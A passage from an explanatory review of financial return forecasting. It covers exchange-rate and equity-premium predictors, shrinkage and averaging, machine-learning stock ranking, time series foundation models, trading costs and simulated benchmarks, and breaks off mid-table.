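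The test period was short, with about 55 one-month forecasts and fewer than five non-overlapping year-ahead forecasts, and the models were estimated on only a few years of data. Poorly estimated coefficients could therefore have caused the failure. In a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), Meese and Rogoff took the coefficients from economic theory and earlier research and estimated only the constant. They tried a wide range of plausible values. None beat the random walk at horizons under twelve months, so estimation error is unlikely to be the main cause. The models probably left out something important, or the relationships changed during the 1970s.

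Their follow-up, *Was It Real?* (1985), extended the data to 1984 and used a new test that remains valid when long-range forecasts overlap. The models did somewhat less badly than in the earlier paper.

Rossi (2013), in *Exchange Rate Predictability*, reviewed the research that followed, reran many of the tests, and concluded that the predictability of exchange rates depends on the model, the inputs, the country and the period. Linear models with few coefficients forecast best. The most promising inputs were a country's net foreign assets and the variables in a Taylor rule, which describes how central banks set interest rates in response to inflation and economic output. Even these worked only for some countries and for short periods, and the random walk without drift remained the hardest benchmark to beat.

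Jackson and Magkonis (2024), in *Exchange rate predictability*, collected 8,413 results from about forty years of studies and divided each model's typical error by that of the random walk. The ratio averaged 1.04, so the models' errors were about 4% larger on average, although many individual results beat the random walk. Other things equal, nonlinear models had errors about 5% larger than linear ones. Studies in top journals reported errors about 3% smaller than other studies, which Jackson and Magkonis interpret as publication bias. If they are right, the true average is higher than 1.04. Studies published after Rossi's review did no better than earlier ones.

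*Virtue or Mirage?* (Kilic, 2026) found mixed evidence for Taylor-rule variables. It used seven of them to predict monthly changes in eight currencies against the dollar. Ordinary regressions fitted on the previous 60 months had an out-of-sample R² between −21% and −29%. Estimating seven coefficients from 60 observations should lower R² by about 12 percentage points, so noise in the coefficients explains perhaps half of the shortfall. Slow-moving inputs may explain some of the rest, because they can drift outside their range in the fitting window.

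Kilic nevertheless found statistically significant evidence of predictability for the pound, the yen and the Norwegian krone. He used the Clark–West test, which corrects for the error that a model adds by estimating its coefficients. The test can therefore detect information in the inputs even when the model's forecasts are much worse than the random walk's, so a significant result does not mean that anyone could have used the model to make better forecasts.

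### Predictors of the stock market

Researchers who forecast stock market returns usually predict the equity premium, which is the market's return above the risk-free rate, and compare their forecasts with its historical average. Welch and Goyal (2008), in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, collected the variables that earlier studies had used to predict the US equity premium, including dividend yields, interest rates and inflation. They gave each regression at least 20 years of data before its first forecast. Most of the regressions did worse than the historical average.

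Welch and Goyal also plotted a running total of the benchmark's squared errors minus the model's. The line rises when the model's error is smaller than the benchmark's and falls when it is larger. For many variables, the apparent success came mainly from the years up to and including the oil shock of 1973–75.

Campbell and Thompson replied that a sensible investor would not have used every forecast those regressions produced. In theory, a high dividend yield should predict high returns. If the estimated coefficient has the opposite sign, they set it to zero, which turns the forecast into the historical average. If the forecast premium is negative, which is also inconsistent with theory, they raise it to zero.

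The first restriction matters fairly often, because with a true monthly R² of 0.5% and 20 years of data, the estimated coefficient has the wrong sign about 14% of the time. Campbell and Thompson found that with such restrictions, most predictors did slightly better than the historical average. The monthly out-of-sample R² for the ratio of long-run average earnings to share prices was 0.43%, which is small but enough to be valuable to an investor according to their Sharpe-ratio formula.

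Rapach, Strauss and Zhou (2010) fitted fifteen regressions with one predictor each and averaged their forecasts with equal weights. In quarterly data from 1965 to 2005, the average had an out-of-sample R² of 3.58%, although most of the fifteen forecasts had a negative R² on their own. For slow-moving predictors, R² grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, so this corresponds to a monthly R² of about 1.2%. When the test began in 1976 instead of 1965, the quarterly R² fell to 1.19%.

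Researchers kept proposing new predictors after 2008. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) tested 29 of them, from 26 papers, on data extended to the end of 2021. More than a third no longer predicted returns even within the full sample. Of those that did, half performed poorly out of sample, and only a few did reasonably well both in and out of sample. These tests were lenient because the data included the periods in which the original researchers had found the predictors.

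### The equity premium in other countries

Foreign markets offer data that played little part in the discovery of the American predictors. Hollstein, Prokopczuk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the equity premium around the globe*, collected monthly returns in US dollars for 81 countries, with the longest series running from 1871 to 2015. They fitted regressions on the previous 20 years and compared each forecast with the historical average. Only 57 countries had records long enough for this part of the study. The average results for the 23 developed markets were:

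| Predictor or method | R² in the full sample | Out-of-sample R² | Countries with a significant out-of-sample gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend yield | 0.34% | −0.95% | 18% |
| Price–earnings ratio | 0.25% | −0.90% | 0% |
| Short-term interest rate | 0.60% | −0.04% | 22% |
| Inflation | 0.35% | −12.87% | 0% |
| Index above its 12-month average | 1.45% | 0.66% | 65% |
| Equal-weighted average of all forecasts | | 0.91% | 70% |

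As in the American data, most economic variables fitted past returns but failed to forecast later ones, while averaging the forecasts worked. Campbell and Thompson's sign restrictions also helped. So did giving less weight to volatile months when fitting the regression, since returns in those months are noisier. The weighting raised the average R² for the dividend yield from −0.95% to 0.14%. It also turned the average from negative to slightly positive for most other predictors, but few of the gains in individual countries were significant.

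Returns were more predictable in poorer and smaller markets. The average forecast had an R² of 0.72% in emerging markets and 2.67% in frontier markets, the least developed group. Hollstein and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to market inefficiency. Stale prices are another possible cause, since monthly returns in frontier markets had an average autocorrelation of 0.21, compared with 0.13 in developed markets.

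Forecasts with a higher R² were not always worth more to investors. In developed markets, using the averaged forecast would have gained an investor with moderate risk aversion the equivalent of only 0.04 percentage points a year before trading costs. The 12-month-average signal had a lower R² but was worth 0.64 points. Hollstein and colleagues explain that averaging produces cautious forecasts, which avoid large errors but rarely change the portfolio much.

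### What ARIMA models achieve on returns

Forecasts from past returns alone have done no better than those from most economic variables. Meese and Rogoff tried six methods of forecasting an exchange rate from its own past, mostly autoregressions, on both raw data and differenced or detrended data. None beat the random walk for the mark at any horizon. One method beat it for the yen at six and twelve months on detrended data, but with so many combinations of method, currency and horizon, a few successes could easily be luck.

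More surprisingly, autoregressive models forecast stock market returns worse than the historical average did in Hollstein and colleagues' backtests. Monthly US returns in their data have an autocorrelation of 0.11 over 145 years, which implies an R² of 1.2% for a first-order autoregression fitted to the whole record. The average autocorrelation of 0.13 for developed markets implies about 1.8%. Estimating one coefficient from 20 years of data lowers the expected out-of-sample R² by only about 0.4 percentage points, so a stable autocorrelation of that size should have produced useful forecasts.

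The likely explanation is that the autocorrelation varied over time or came largely from a few extreme episodes. A model with several lags would also have more coefficients to estimate. The 12-month-average signal also uses past prices, but it worked better. It can take only two values, so one extreme month cannot produce an extreme forecast.

Aysun and Guldi (2026), in *Revisiting exchange rate predictability*, scored ARIMA's rolling one-month-ahead forecasts of monthly percentage changes in the dollar–pound rate. Five machine-learning methods consistently beat the random walk on these changes, but only neural networks, under one particular design, reliably beat ARIMA. This suggests that ARIMA also did better than the random walk.

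The value of beating a random walk forecast depends on whether the researcher applies it to prices or to price changes. A random walk in prices forecasts a change of zero, while a random walk in changes forecasts that next month's change will equal this month's. When changes are uncorrelated, the second forecast has twice the average squared error of the first, so almost any model can beat it.

Monthly averages can also make an ARIMA model appear to forecast well. Meese and Rogoff noted that if daily prices follow a random walk, the monthly averages of those prices do not. A rise late in January lifts January's average only a little but lifts February's in full, so changes in the averages have an autocorrelation of about 0.25. An ARIMA model can exploit this autocorrelation to reach an R² of about 6% against a no-change forecast, but nobody can trade at last month's average price.

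For a forecaster who needs next month's average price for budgeting, the latest daily price is a better starting point than last month's average. Under an exact random walk, its typical error is 29% smaller. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, reports that daily data improved accuracy by up to 40% compared with monthly averages. Much of a gain that large would not require predicting daily changes. But the paper also reports real-time predictability in trade-weighted exchange rates for up to half of the countries it covers, and finds that these rates behave less like random walks than rates between two currencies do.

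### Why shrinking and averaging help

The forecasts that did best in these tests all made limited use of the data. When the signal is weak, much of an estimated coefficient is noise. Suppose that a forecaster multiplies the estimated coefficient by a number $\lambda$ between zero and one. With one predictor and $n$ months of data, the expected out-of-sample R² is roughly

$$R^2_{OS} \approx 2\lambda R^2 - \lambda^2\left(R^2 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

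where $R^2$ is the true predictability. At $\lambda = 1$ this is the earlier formula for an ordinary regression, and at $\lambda = 0$ the forecast is the historical average. For a true monthly R² of 0.5%, the results are:

| Share of the coefficient kept | 20 years of data | 10 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.08% | −0.33% |
| 50% | 0.27% | 0.17% |
| 25% | 0.19% | 0.17% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

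Halving the coefficient more than triples the expected R² with 20 years of data and turns it from negative to positive with 10 years. R² improves because halving the forecast removes three quarters of the squared error caused by noise in the coefficient but keeps three quarters of the signal's benefit.

Averaging works in a similar way. Suppose there are ten uncorrelated predictors, each with a true R² of 0.2%, and 20 years of data. A regression on any one of them has an expected out-of-sample R² of −0.22%, and a single regression on all ten has −2.2%, because the estimation errors add up. The average of the ten separate forecasts has +0.34%. Averaging is a strong form of shrinkage, because each predictor contributes only a tenth of its estimated effect. In this example it shrinks the effects too much, since keeping about a third of each would give 0.65%. Averaged forecasts can therefore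 be reliable but too heavily shrunk to be of much use, as in Hollstein and colleagues' results.

More elaborate methods try to learn from the data which predictors to keep. The elastic net, which shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero, had an average R² of −4.97% in the developed markets. When signals are this weak, the choice of predictors is noisy, and equal weights make it unnecessary.

Shrinkage cannot produce a useful forecast if the inputs contain no signal. Kilic also transformed his inputs into 12,000 random nonlinear combinations and used ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients. With 12 months of data, ordinary regression on the original inputs had an R² between −449% and −2,866%, whereas the heavily shrunk model had one between −2% and −8%. Most of that improvement came from pulling the forecasts toward those of the random walk. With 60 months of data, the R² was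 positive for the Australian dollar, the Swiss franc and the yen, at 1.5% or less, but the average across all eight currencies was negative and remained so across the wide range of penalties Kilic tried.

### Hindsight and a single history

A backtest estimates the model's coefficients only from earlier returns, but it cannot stop later returns from influencing the researcher's choice of model. Rapach, Strauss and Zhou's backtest starts in 1965, but their list of predictors reflected research from later decades. An investor in 1965 would not have known which fifteen variables to average, or that averaging was a good idea. Hollstein and colleagues took their signals based on past prices from papers published in 2014 and 2020, which had found that the signals worked in American data. Testing the signals abroad is fairer, but the test is not independent because stock markets in different countries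 often rise and fall together.

Backtests also do little to protect researchers who try many variables from being misled by luck. Over 50 years, a worthless forecast that varies as much as a genuine one with a monthly R² of 0.5% would have an out-of-sample R² of −0.5% on average, with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. It would therefore beat the true average return about 19% of the time. If researchers tested twenty independent forecasts of this kind, the chance of at least one having a positive R² would be 99%. Publishing only the successes would then fill the literature with worthless predictors that had passed an out-of-sample test.

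A profitable backtest can also depend on a trend that happened to last. Kilic's Taylor-rule strategies produced an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.40 when he fitted the shrunk model on ten-year windows without a constant. When he added a constant, the profits were no longer statistically significant. Without one, the other coefficients absorbed each currency's average drift, so the strategies mostly held currencies that kept rising and sold those that kept falling.

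Researchers can observe only one twentieth century, so they cannot measure how often such trends continue. In Hollstein and colleagues' data, the average log return on American shares above the risk-free rate was 6.2% a year, compared with 1.8% across developed markets and −2.0% in Germany, all in dollars. The historical average is a strong benchmark for the United States partly because that market kept doing well, which an investor in 1900 could not have known it would do.

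## Backtests of return forecasts from machine learning

The regressions in the previous section could fit only straight-line relationships between a few inputs and the next return. Machine-learning models can also fit curves, thresholds and combinations of inputs, but this flexibility makes them more likely to fit noise. Models that forecast one asset from its own past have rarely beaten the historical average or a forecast of zero, but those that rank thousands of stocks against each other have earned large profits in backtests, mostly in small stocks and before trading costs.

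### One series at a time

*Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (2026), from the US Office of Financial Research, is the broadest comparison of single-series forecasts. It tests twelve methods on 25 financial datasets. Twelve datasets contain returns on assets such as stocks, bonds, currencies and commodities. Five contain basis spreads, gaps between two prices or interest rates that should be almost equal, such as the price of a Treasury bond and the price implied by a futures contract on it. The other eight include bank balance sheets and other financial indicators.

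Jeremiah Bejarano and six coauthors built the benchmark and describe it in *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets*. They cleaned each dataset by the standard procedure for its market and gave every method the same data. The methods used no outside inputs, only the past of the series. According to *Financial Time Series Forecasting Repository (FTSFR)*, a course page on the project, they range from ARIMA and exponential smoothing to recent neural networks. The median out-of-sample R² values, measured against the historical average, were:

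| Type of series | Classical (3 methods) | Hybrid (2 methods) | Deep learning (6 methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | −3.8% | −2.5% | −2.9% |
| Basis spreads | 56.9% | 62.1% | 62.4% |
| Bank and other series | 3.0% | 9.7% | 4.4% |

In every family of methods, the typical result for returns was worse than using the historical average as the forecast. The mean R² was −7.9% for the classical methods, −34.7% for the hybrids and −25.8% for deep learning, so the newer methods' worst failures were larger.

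The only hint of an advantage on returns comes from another score, the mean absolute scaled error, which usually divides a method's average absolute error by that of a no-change forecast on the fitting data. The median was 0.73 for deep learning and 0.75 for the historical average. Scores well below 1 are easy to reach here because the no-change forecast, which repeats the last return, is a weak benchmark, as it was for exchange-rate changes. If returns are unrelated to one another and normally distributed, forecasting their true mean gives a score of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

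Basis spreads are easier to forecast partly because some pressures recur, such as a shortage of funding at the end of each quarter. The historical average is also a weak benchmark for a series that moves slowly. If a spread had an autocorrelation of 0.8, repeating its latest value would give an R² of 60%, and the best linear forecast from that value would give 64%. In the Office of Financial Research's table, the newer methods raise the median R² on these spreads from 57% to 62% and reduce the median scaled error by about 30%, a smaller gain than the doubling of predictive accuracy that the Office describes.

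### How a time series foundation model works

A time series foundation model is a neural network that learns from a very large collection of series and can then forecast a new one without further training. The idea comes from language models, which learn to predict the next word from the words before it. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) describes two widely used examples, Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM.

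Chronos converts each number into a token, the equivalent of a word. It first divides the series by its average absolute value. For stock returns of +1%, −2%, +0.5%, −0.5% and +1%, that average is 1%, so the scaled values are 1, −2, 0.5, −0.5 and 1. Chronos then assigns each value to one of a fixed set of narrow bins between −15 and 15. With 4,000 bins, each would cover about 0.0075 percentage points of return in this example.

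A transformer, the type of network used in language models, then compares the positions in the sequence and weights them by how much they help to predict the next token. It outputs a probability for each bin. The forecaster draws bins at random according to these probabilities and converts them back into returns. Rahimikia and colleagues used the average of 20 draws as their forecast.

TimesFM cuts the series into patches, normally of 32 values, so 512 days of returns make 16 patches. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers, relates it to earlier patches and outputs the next stretch of values directly, without bins. TimesFM learns by minimizing squared error, while Chronos learns by assigning more probability to the correct bin.

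A forecaster can apply such a model as published (zero-shot forecasting), continue training it on financial data (fine-tuning), or keep only its design and estimate every coefficient from financial data (pretraining from scratch). The published models were trained largely on series with trends and seasonal cycles, which are weak or absent in daily returns.

### Foundation models on single assets

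Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin compared six pretrained models with five networks that they trained separately for each stock. They forecast the daily returns of Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, JPMorgan and Meta in ten windows of 20 trading days between August 2024 and February 2026. They treated each stock's simple and log returns as separate tasks, and a pretrained model had the smallest error in eight of the ten.

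In six of the ten tasks, even the winning model had a larger average error than a forecast of zero. Only two results were significantly better than a forecast of zero, Chronos on Amazon and Moirai-2.0 on Alphabet, both with a p-value of 0.042. The main results table lists ten significance tests. If all ten forecasts were useless and the tests were independent, the chance of two or more significant results at the 5% level would be about 9%. The chance is higher here because the tests on pretrained models covered only the best performer for each stock.

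The size of the Alphabet result is also hard to believe. Moirai-2.0 cut the average error by 23%, which would imply an R² of about 40% if returns and errors were normally distributed. The count of eight wins is uncertain too, because one of the locally trained networks has smaller errors than the declared winners on Apple and JPMorgan in the table of significance tests.

Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, ran a larger test with an analysis plan fixed in advance. The study applied five pretrained models to Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures, with forecasts 5, 30, 60 and 120 minutes ahead. Each model received four versions of the input, including raw prices, log returns and returns scaled by volatility. None of the 160 combinations of model, future, horizon and input beat a no-change forecast on data from January 2025 to spring 2026. The best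 combination's average error was 0.7% larger than that of the no-change forecast. A further 120 combinations also failed to beat the no-change forecast on data from September and October 2026.

The plan was a time-stamped file on the researcher's own system, which protects less against later changes than a public registration would. Some of the models may also have learned from part of the test period, but that would normally have made their results look better.

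Most of the errors came from forecasts that were too large. When Upadhyay rescaled each forecast by the factor that worked best in hindsight, the best error ratios were between 0.9965 and 1.002, close to those of a simple regression on the same inputs. Changing the inputs changed the size of the forecasts but hardly improved their direction.

The same forecasts would have looked impressive on other measures. Their correlation with the price level was above 0.9996, although the no-change forecast's was even higher. Another measure ranks the forecasts made at different times of one day and correlates the ranking with the returns that followed. On this measure, a trivial rule that always predicts a move back toward an average price had a correlation of 0.35. A price that was high relative to the rest of the day was often followed by a fall, because the rest of the day includes the prices that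 came next. Randomizing the signs of the returns still produced about 95% of the correlation.

Upadhyay also tested Kronos, a model pretrained on more than 12 billion records of financial prices. Its daily forecasts had a significant correlation of 0.12 with the next session's Nasdaq return over 349 sessions. Trading one small futures contract on the direction of the forecast would have earned $4,682, compared with $13,587 from holding the contract throughout. In later data, the correlation disappeared for the Nasdaq but appeared for the S&P 500, where it had been insignificant. Upadhyay cites Konat and Sarwas (2026), who found that four pretrained models did not outperform a random walk on 19 bond and currency instruments.

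### Ranking thousands of stocks

Machine learning has done better at predicting which stocks will outperform others. Much of this research builds on *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* by Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), who used monthly returns on nearly 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016 and 94 characteristics of each stock, such as size, recent returns and trading volume. They also multiplied each characteristic by eight market-wide variables, including interest rates and dividend yields, and added 74 industry indicators, for a total of 94 × 9 + 74 = 920 inputs.

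They trained the models on the first 18 years, used the next 12 to choose settings, and tested on 1987–2016. Each year they refitted the models with more data. Their benchmark was a forecast of zero, because the historical average of a single stock is so noisy that using it would have raised every model's monthly R² by about three percentage points. The results were:

| Model | Monthly out-of-sample R² |
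|---|---|
| Regression on all 920 inputs | −3.46% |
| Regression on size, book-to-market ratio and past returns | 0.16% |
| Elastic net | 0.11% |
| Regressions on a few combinations of the inputs | 0.26% to 0.27% |
| Trees and neural networks | 0.33% to 0.40% |

The full regression did much worse than its number of observations would suggest. By the earlier $k/n$ rule, estimating 920 coefficients from a million monthly stock returns should lower R² by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the actual drop was more than thirty times as large. Stocks move together, so the sample has far fewer than a million independent observations, and the relationships may also have changed after the training period.

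The best models could fit interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose small stocks tend to rebound after a bad month and large ones do not. A linear regression with separate terms for size and last month's return predicts the same rebound for both. A regression tree can first divide stocks by size and then divide only the small ones by last month's return. Its forecast for each stock is the average past return of the stock's final group. Boosted trees add up the forecasts of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones, while random forests average the forecasts of trees grown on random samples.

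A neural network fits interactions between inputs by passing weighted sums of them through layers of simple nonlinear functions. Gu and colleagues used a function that replaces negative values with zero. An extension of linear regression that allowed curves but no interactions did not reliably beat the linear models.

Neural networks performed best with three layers between input and output, and the selected decision trees had fewer than six final groups on average. Gu and colleagues attribute the better performance of smaller models to having less data and a weaker signal than in problems such as image recognition. Almost every method relied most on price trends, followed by measures of how easily a stock trades and how volatile it is.

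Averaging the individual forecasts also helped to predict the whole market. Trees and neural networks had a monthly R² of 1.08% to 1.80% for the S&P 500, compared with −0.22% for the three-input regression. Adjusting an investment in the index according to a neural network's forecasts raised the yearly Sharpe ratio from 0.51 to 0.77. This is roughly consistent with Campbell and Thompson's formula, which gives a Sharpe ratio of about 0.70 for an R² of 1.8%. But the test covers only one index over 30 years, and the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio over that time is about 0.18.

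The results for portfolios of stocks were stronger. Gu and colleagues tested a strategy that each month bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and shorted the tenth with the lowest. With neural-network forecasts, the strategy had an annualized Sharpe ratio of 2.45 when stocks were weighted equally and 1.35 when they were weighted by market value. With forecasts from the three-input regression, the ratios were 0.83 and 0.61, respectively.

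### How a tiny R² becomes a large Sharpe ratio

These Sharpe ratios come from making many small bets at once. With a monthly R² of 0.4%, the forecast has a correlation of about 0.06 with the return. If an investor bets on one asset with an average return of zero and sizes each bet by the forecast, her monthly Sharpe ratio is about 0.06, or 0.22 a year. With $N$ independent bets of this kind, the expected profit grows in proportion to $N$, but its standard deviation grows only with $\sqrt{N}$. The yearly Sharpe ratio is therefore roughly

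$$S \approx \sqrt{12\,N R^2}$$

Investors know a version of this formula as the fundamental law of active management. For a monthly R² of 0.4%, it gives:

| Independent bets per month | Yearly Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 |

Gu and colleagues had more than 6,200 stocks in an average month, but bets on them were not independent. If the outcomes of $N$ bets have an average correlation of $c$ with one another, the bets are equivalent to about $N/(1+(N-1)c)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 1%, 6,200 bets are equivalent to only 98. By the formula relating the Sharpe ratio to the number of independent bets, the ratio of 2.45 corresponds to about 125 bets and the ratio of 1.35 to about 38.

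A portfolio built by ranking stocks can do well even when R² is negative, as in the earlier example of a model that was too optimistic about three stocks. This can also happen when forecasts are exaggerated. Suppose forecasts have a true R² of 0.5%, and a model multiplies each one by ten. The ranking and the portfolio stay the same, but the out-of-sample R² falls to −40%.

Many simultaneous bets also make luck a less likely explanation. By Noguer i Alonso's formula, detecting a true Sharpe ratio of 2.45 takes about 1.3 years, compared with decades for a forecast of the whole market. The doubts about these portfolios are therefore about whether an investor could have known which inputs to use and traded the chosen stocks cheaply enough.

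### Inputs chosen with hindsight

Like the predictors in Rapach, Strauss and Zhou's backtest, many of the characteristics that Gu and colleagues used became known only after researchers had studied the same returns. Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*, measured the effect by generating more than 18,000 signals mechanically from combinations of items in company accounts. They used the same kind of training, validation and test periods, and tested on 1987–2019. The Sharpe ratios were:

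| Inputs and method | Equal weights | Weighted by company size |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues' inputs, boosted trees | 1.73 | 0.81 |
| 18,000 accounting signals, boosted trees | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| 120 past monthly returns, boosted trees | 1.77 | 0.66 |
| 18,000 accounting signals, ranked by past success | 1.60 | 1.17 |

When Li and colleagues gave their own models published signals, the equal-weighted portfolios had Sharpe ratios between 2.21 and 3.64. Faulty programming therefore does not explain the weaker results, and the choice of inputs clearly has a large effect on performance.

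It is less clear how much of the gap is due to hindsight. The 18,000 signals contain no past returns, although price trends were the most useful inputs in Gu and colleagues' study. When stocks had equal weights, boosted trees using only the past 120 monthly returns did about as well as those using Gu and colleagues' inputs. An investor in 1987 could have had this return data but, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, probably not the computing power or the modern algorithms.

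The last row of the table shows that a simpler method did better with the same accounting data. Each year, Li and colleagues built a long–short portfolio from every signal and ranked the signals by how reliably their portfolios had earned risk-adjusted returns in the past. They then bought the portfolios of the best tenth and shorted those of the worst tenth. This method has less to learn because it judges each signal separately and weights the chosen ones equally. As with the averaged market forecasts, restricting the model worked better than estimating everything at once.

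### Foundation models as stock pickers

Rahimikia and colleagues tested whether foundation models could replace these specialized methods. In the November 2026 revision of their paper, they forecast next-day returns above the risk-free rate for about 10,000 US stocks from 2001 to 2023. The models' only inputs were each stock's own returns over the last 5, 21, 252 or 512 trading days. They built the test portfolio by the same rule as Gu and colleagues but reselected its stocks every day.

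The comparison model was CatBoost, a boosted-tree program. With 512 days of past returns, the results before trading costs were:

| Model | R² against zero | Direction right | Sharpe ratio, equal weights | Sharpe ratio, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.03% | 51.2% | 6.39 | 0.32 |
| Chronos, zero-shot | −1.37% | 51.0% | 2.92 | 0.29 |
| TimesFM, zero-shot | −2.80% | 49.8% | −0.18 | −0.25 |
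| Chronos, fine-tuned | −1.89% | 50.3% | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| TimesFM, fine-tuned | −146.79% | 50.0% | −0.73 | −0.07 |
| Chronos, pretrained on US returns | −0.59% | 51.4% | 5.42 | 1.04 |
| TimesFM, pretrained on US returns | −14.75% | 51.1% | 3.61 | 0.51 |

Even weak forecasts can produce the very high Sharpe ratios. An annual ratio of 6.39 corresponds to about 0.40 a day. If the portfolio had the equivalent of 100 independent bets a day, a true R² of about 0.16% per stock would be enough to reach that ratio. Such a forecast would get the direction right 51.3% of the time, close to CatBoost's actual 51.2%.

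The zero-shot models often ranked stocks in the wrong order. Given only five days of returns, Chronos had a Sharpe ratio of −3.99, which is too negative to be bad luck. Rahimikia and colleagues suggest that it extended recent moves, whereas daily returns tend to reverse. Trading against its forecasts would have been profitable before costs, but an investor would have needed to know that in advance. Results varied widely among newer models. Toto, for example, had a Sharpe ratio of 6.10 when given 512 days of returns, although its R² was −111%.

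Fine-tuning reduced Chronos's squared errors with shorter histories but increased them with 512 days of history, and the best portfolio based on a fine-tuned model had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.07. Rahimikia and colleagues used the developers' recommended settings, so more carefully chosen settings might have worked better.

Pretraining from scratch on US returns helped much more, even though the models were far smaller. The best Chronos version had about 46 million coefficients, compared with 710 million in the public model. These models also provide a fairer test, because Rahimikia and colleagues trained a new one for each year using only earlier data. The public models may have learned from series that overlap the test period, a problem language models share.

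More data improved some of these models further. Rahimikia and colleagues added returns from other countries and up to 153 monthly company characteristics, treating each characteristic as a separate series. This raised the Sharpe ratio of TimesFM with 512 days of returns from 3.61 to 7.62, above CatBoost's 6.39. The ratio still reached 7.07 with artificial curves in place of the company characteristics. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from more varied training data, and little from the financial information in the characteristics. Adding foreign returns lowered CatBoost's ratio to 4.67.

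Even after these additions, the foundation models had larger squared errors than CatBoost on US stocks. Choosing settings by squared error alone could also lead to a much worse portfolio. When Rahimikia and colleagues increased the patch length from 32 to 128 days in a version of TimesFM trained on global returns, its R² rose by 45 percentage points, but its Sharpe ratio fell by 3.66.

### Small stocks and trading costs

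The profits came mostly from small companies. When Rahimikia and colleagues built separate portfolios by company size, CatBoost with 512 days of returns had a Sharpe ratio of 12.69 among the smallest quarter of stocks and 0.16 among the largest. Chronos pretrained on US returns had ratios of 10.99 and 0.82. Rahimikia and colleagues report a similar pattern in a study by Jiang and colleagues (2023), who trained networks on images of price charts. That study's weekly strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 7.15 with equal weights, but 1.02 among the 500 largest stocks.

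Some of the predictability in small stocks may come from stale prices and from the bounce between buying and selling prices. A model can learn to predict these effects, but an investor usually cannot profit from them. They may also help explain why the best daily R² was far higher in Germany (7.7%) and India (4.7%) than in the United States, although the study did not test this.

Avramov, Cheng and Metzker had already found in 2023 that machine-learning strategies became less profitable under economic restrictions, such as leaving out very small or financially distressed companies. Rahimikia and colleagues cite this result alongside their own estimates of trading costs. They subtracted a fixed charge from every position every day, even if the portfolio had held the stock since the day before. With 512 days of past returns and equal weights, the Sharpe ratios were:

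| Model | No costs | 0.11% for large stocks, 0.21% for small | 0.20% for all | 0.40% for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 6.39 | 0.16 | −0.47 | −7.32 |
| Chronos, pretrained on US returns | 5.42 | −1.34 | −2.00 | −9.42 |
| TimesFM, with global returns and company characteristics | 7.62 | 0.60 | −0.07 | −7.75 |
| TimesFM, with global returns and artificial series | 7.07 | 0.71 | 0.06 | −6.95 |

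CatBoost earned 47% a year before costs, or 0.19% per trading day. A daily charge of 0.20% adds up to about 50% a year, enough to turn the profit into a loss.

These charges are a rough guide to actual costs. They are too high for a stock that the portfolio keeps for several days, since holding it requires no trade. But replacing one stock with another takes two trades, so a daily charge of 0.20% on a portfolio that changes completely every day amounts to only 0.10% per trade. A strategy that traded only when the expected gain exceeded the cost might keep more of its profit, but Rahimikia and colleagues did not test one.

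Fixed charges also leave out some limits on trading small stocks. Large orders move the price against the buyer, so costs rise with the amount invested. Short sellers must find shares to borrow, pay a fee and return them if the lender asks. The daily sorting rule ignores all of this and assumes an investor can short every stock in the bottom tenth.

Concentrating on large companies lowers the cost of each trade but also removes most of the profit. With more weight on larger companies, portfolios based on forecasts from Chronos pretrained on US returns earned at most 11% a year before costs. Even at the lower rate of 0.11% a day, trading costs would be about 28% a year.

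The signals also seem to have weakened. Sharpe ratios before costs declined toward the end of the 2001–2023 test period for all the methods in the study, including CatBoost and the foundation models, so the full-period averages probably overstate what the strategies would have earned in the final years.

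## Simulations in which the true process is known

Researchers cannot tell from price data alone why the signals in Rahimikia and colleagues' backtest weakened. Competition may have removed the patterns, the market may have changed, or the last few years may have been unlucky. They have only one price history and cannot rerun it without one of these causes.

In a simulation, the researcher writes the equations that generate the returns, so she knows how much of each return is predictable. She can also produce as many histories as she likes and change one feature at a time. If a method fails on simulated returns whose equations never change, a structural break cannot be the reason.

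### Six kinds of artificial market

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FinStressTS*, built a benchmark from six families of simulated returns:

| Family | How the equations generate returns |
|---|---|
| Volatility clustering | Variance follows a GARCH(1,1) process |
| Multi-scale persistence | Variance depends on squared shocks over the last day, week and month |
| Heavy tails | GARCH with Student's t shocks and occasional outliers |
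| Regime switching | The whole market moves between up, stable and down states |
| Self-exciting jumps | Each jump makes further jumps more likely for a while |
| Sparse jumps | Many periods have no jumps at all |

Each family has five settings, for a total of 30. In the regime-switching family, for example, one setting has more frequent switches and another makes the three states harder to tell apart. For every setting, Sun and colleagues generated 50 related series of 2,000 steps. They trained the methods on the first 1,200 steps, used the next 400 for validation and tested one-step-ahead forecasts on the last 400.

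They scored each method by its average absolute error divided by the standard deviation of the test returns, so lower is better. The comparison included an AR(1) model, two other classical regressions, DLinear (a linear model that separates a trend from the rest of the series) and six transformers. These are some of the scores:

| Setting | Last value | AR(1) | DLinear | PatchTST | Autoformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
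| Volatility clustering, baseline | 1.127 | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.807 | 0.863 |
| Extreme tails | 0.823 | 0.563 | 0.566 | 0.576 | 0.651 |
| Persistent regimes | 0.711 | 0.636 | 0.750 | 0.640 | 0.843 |
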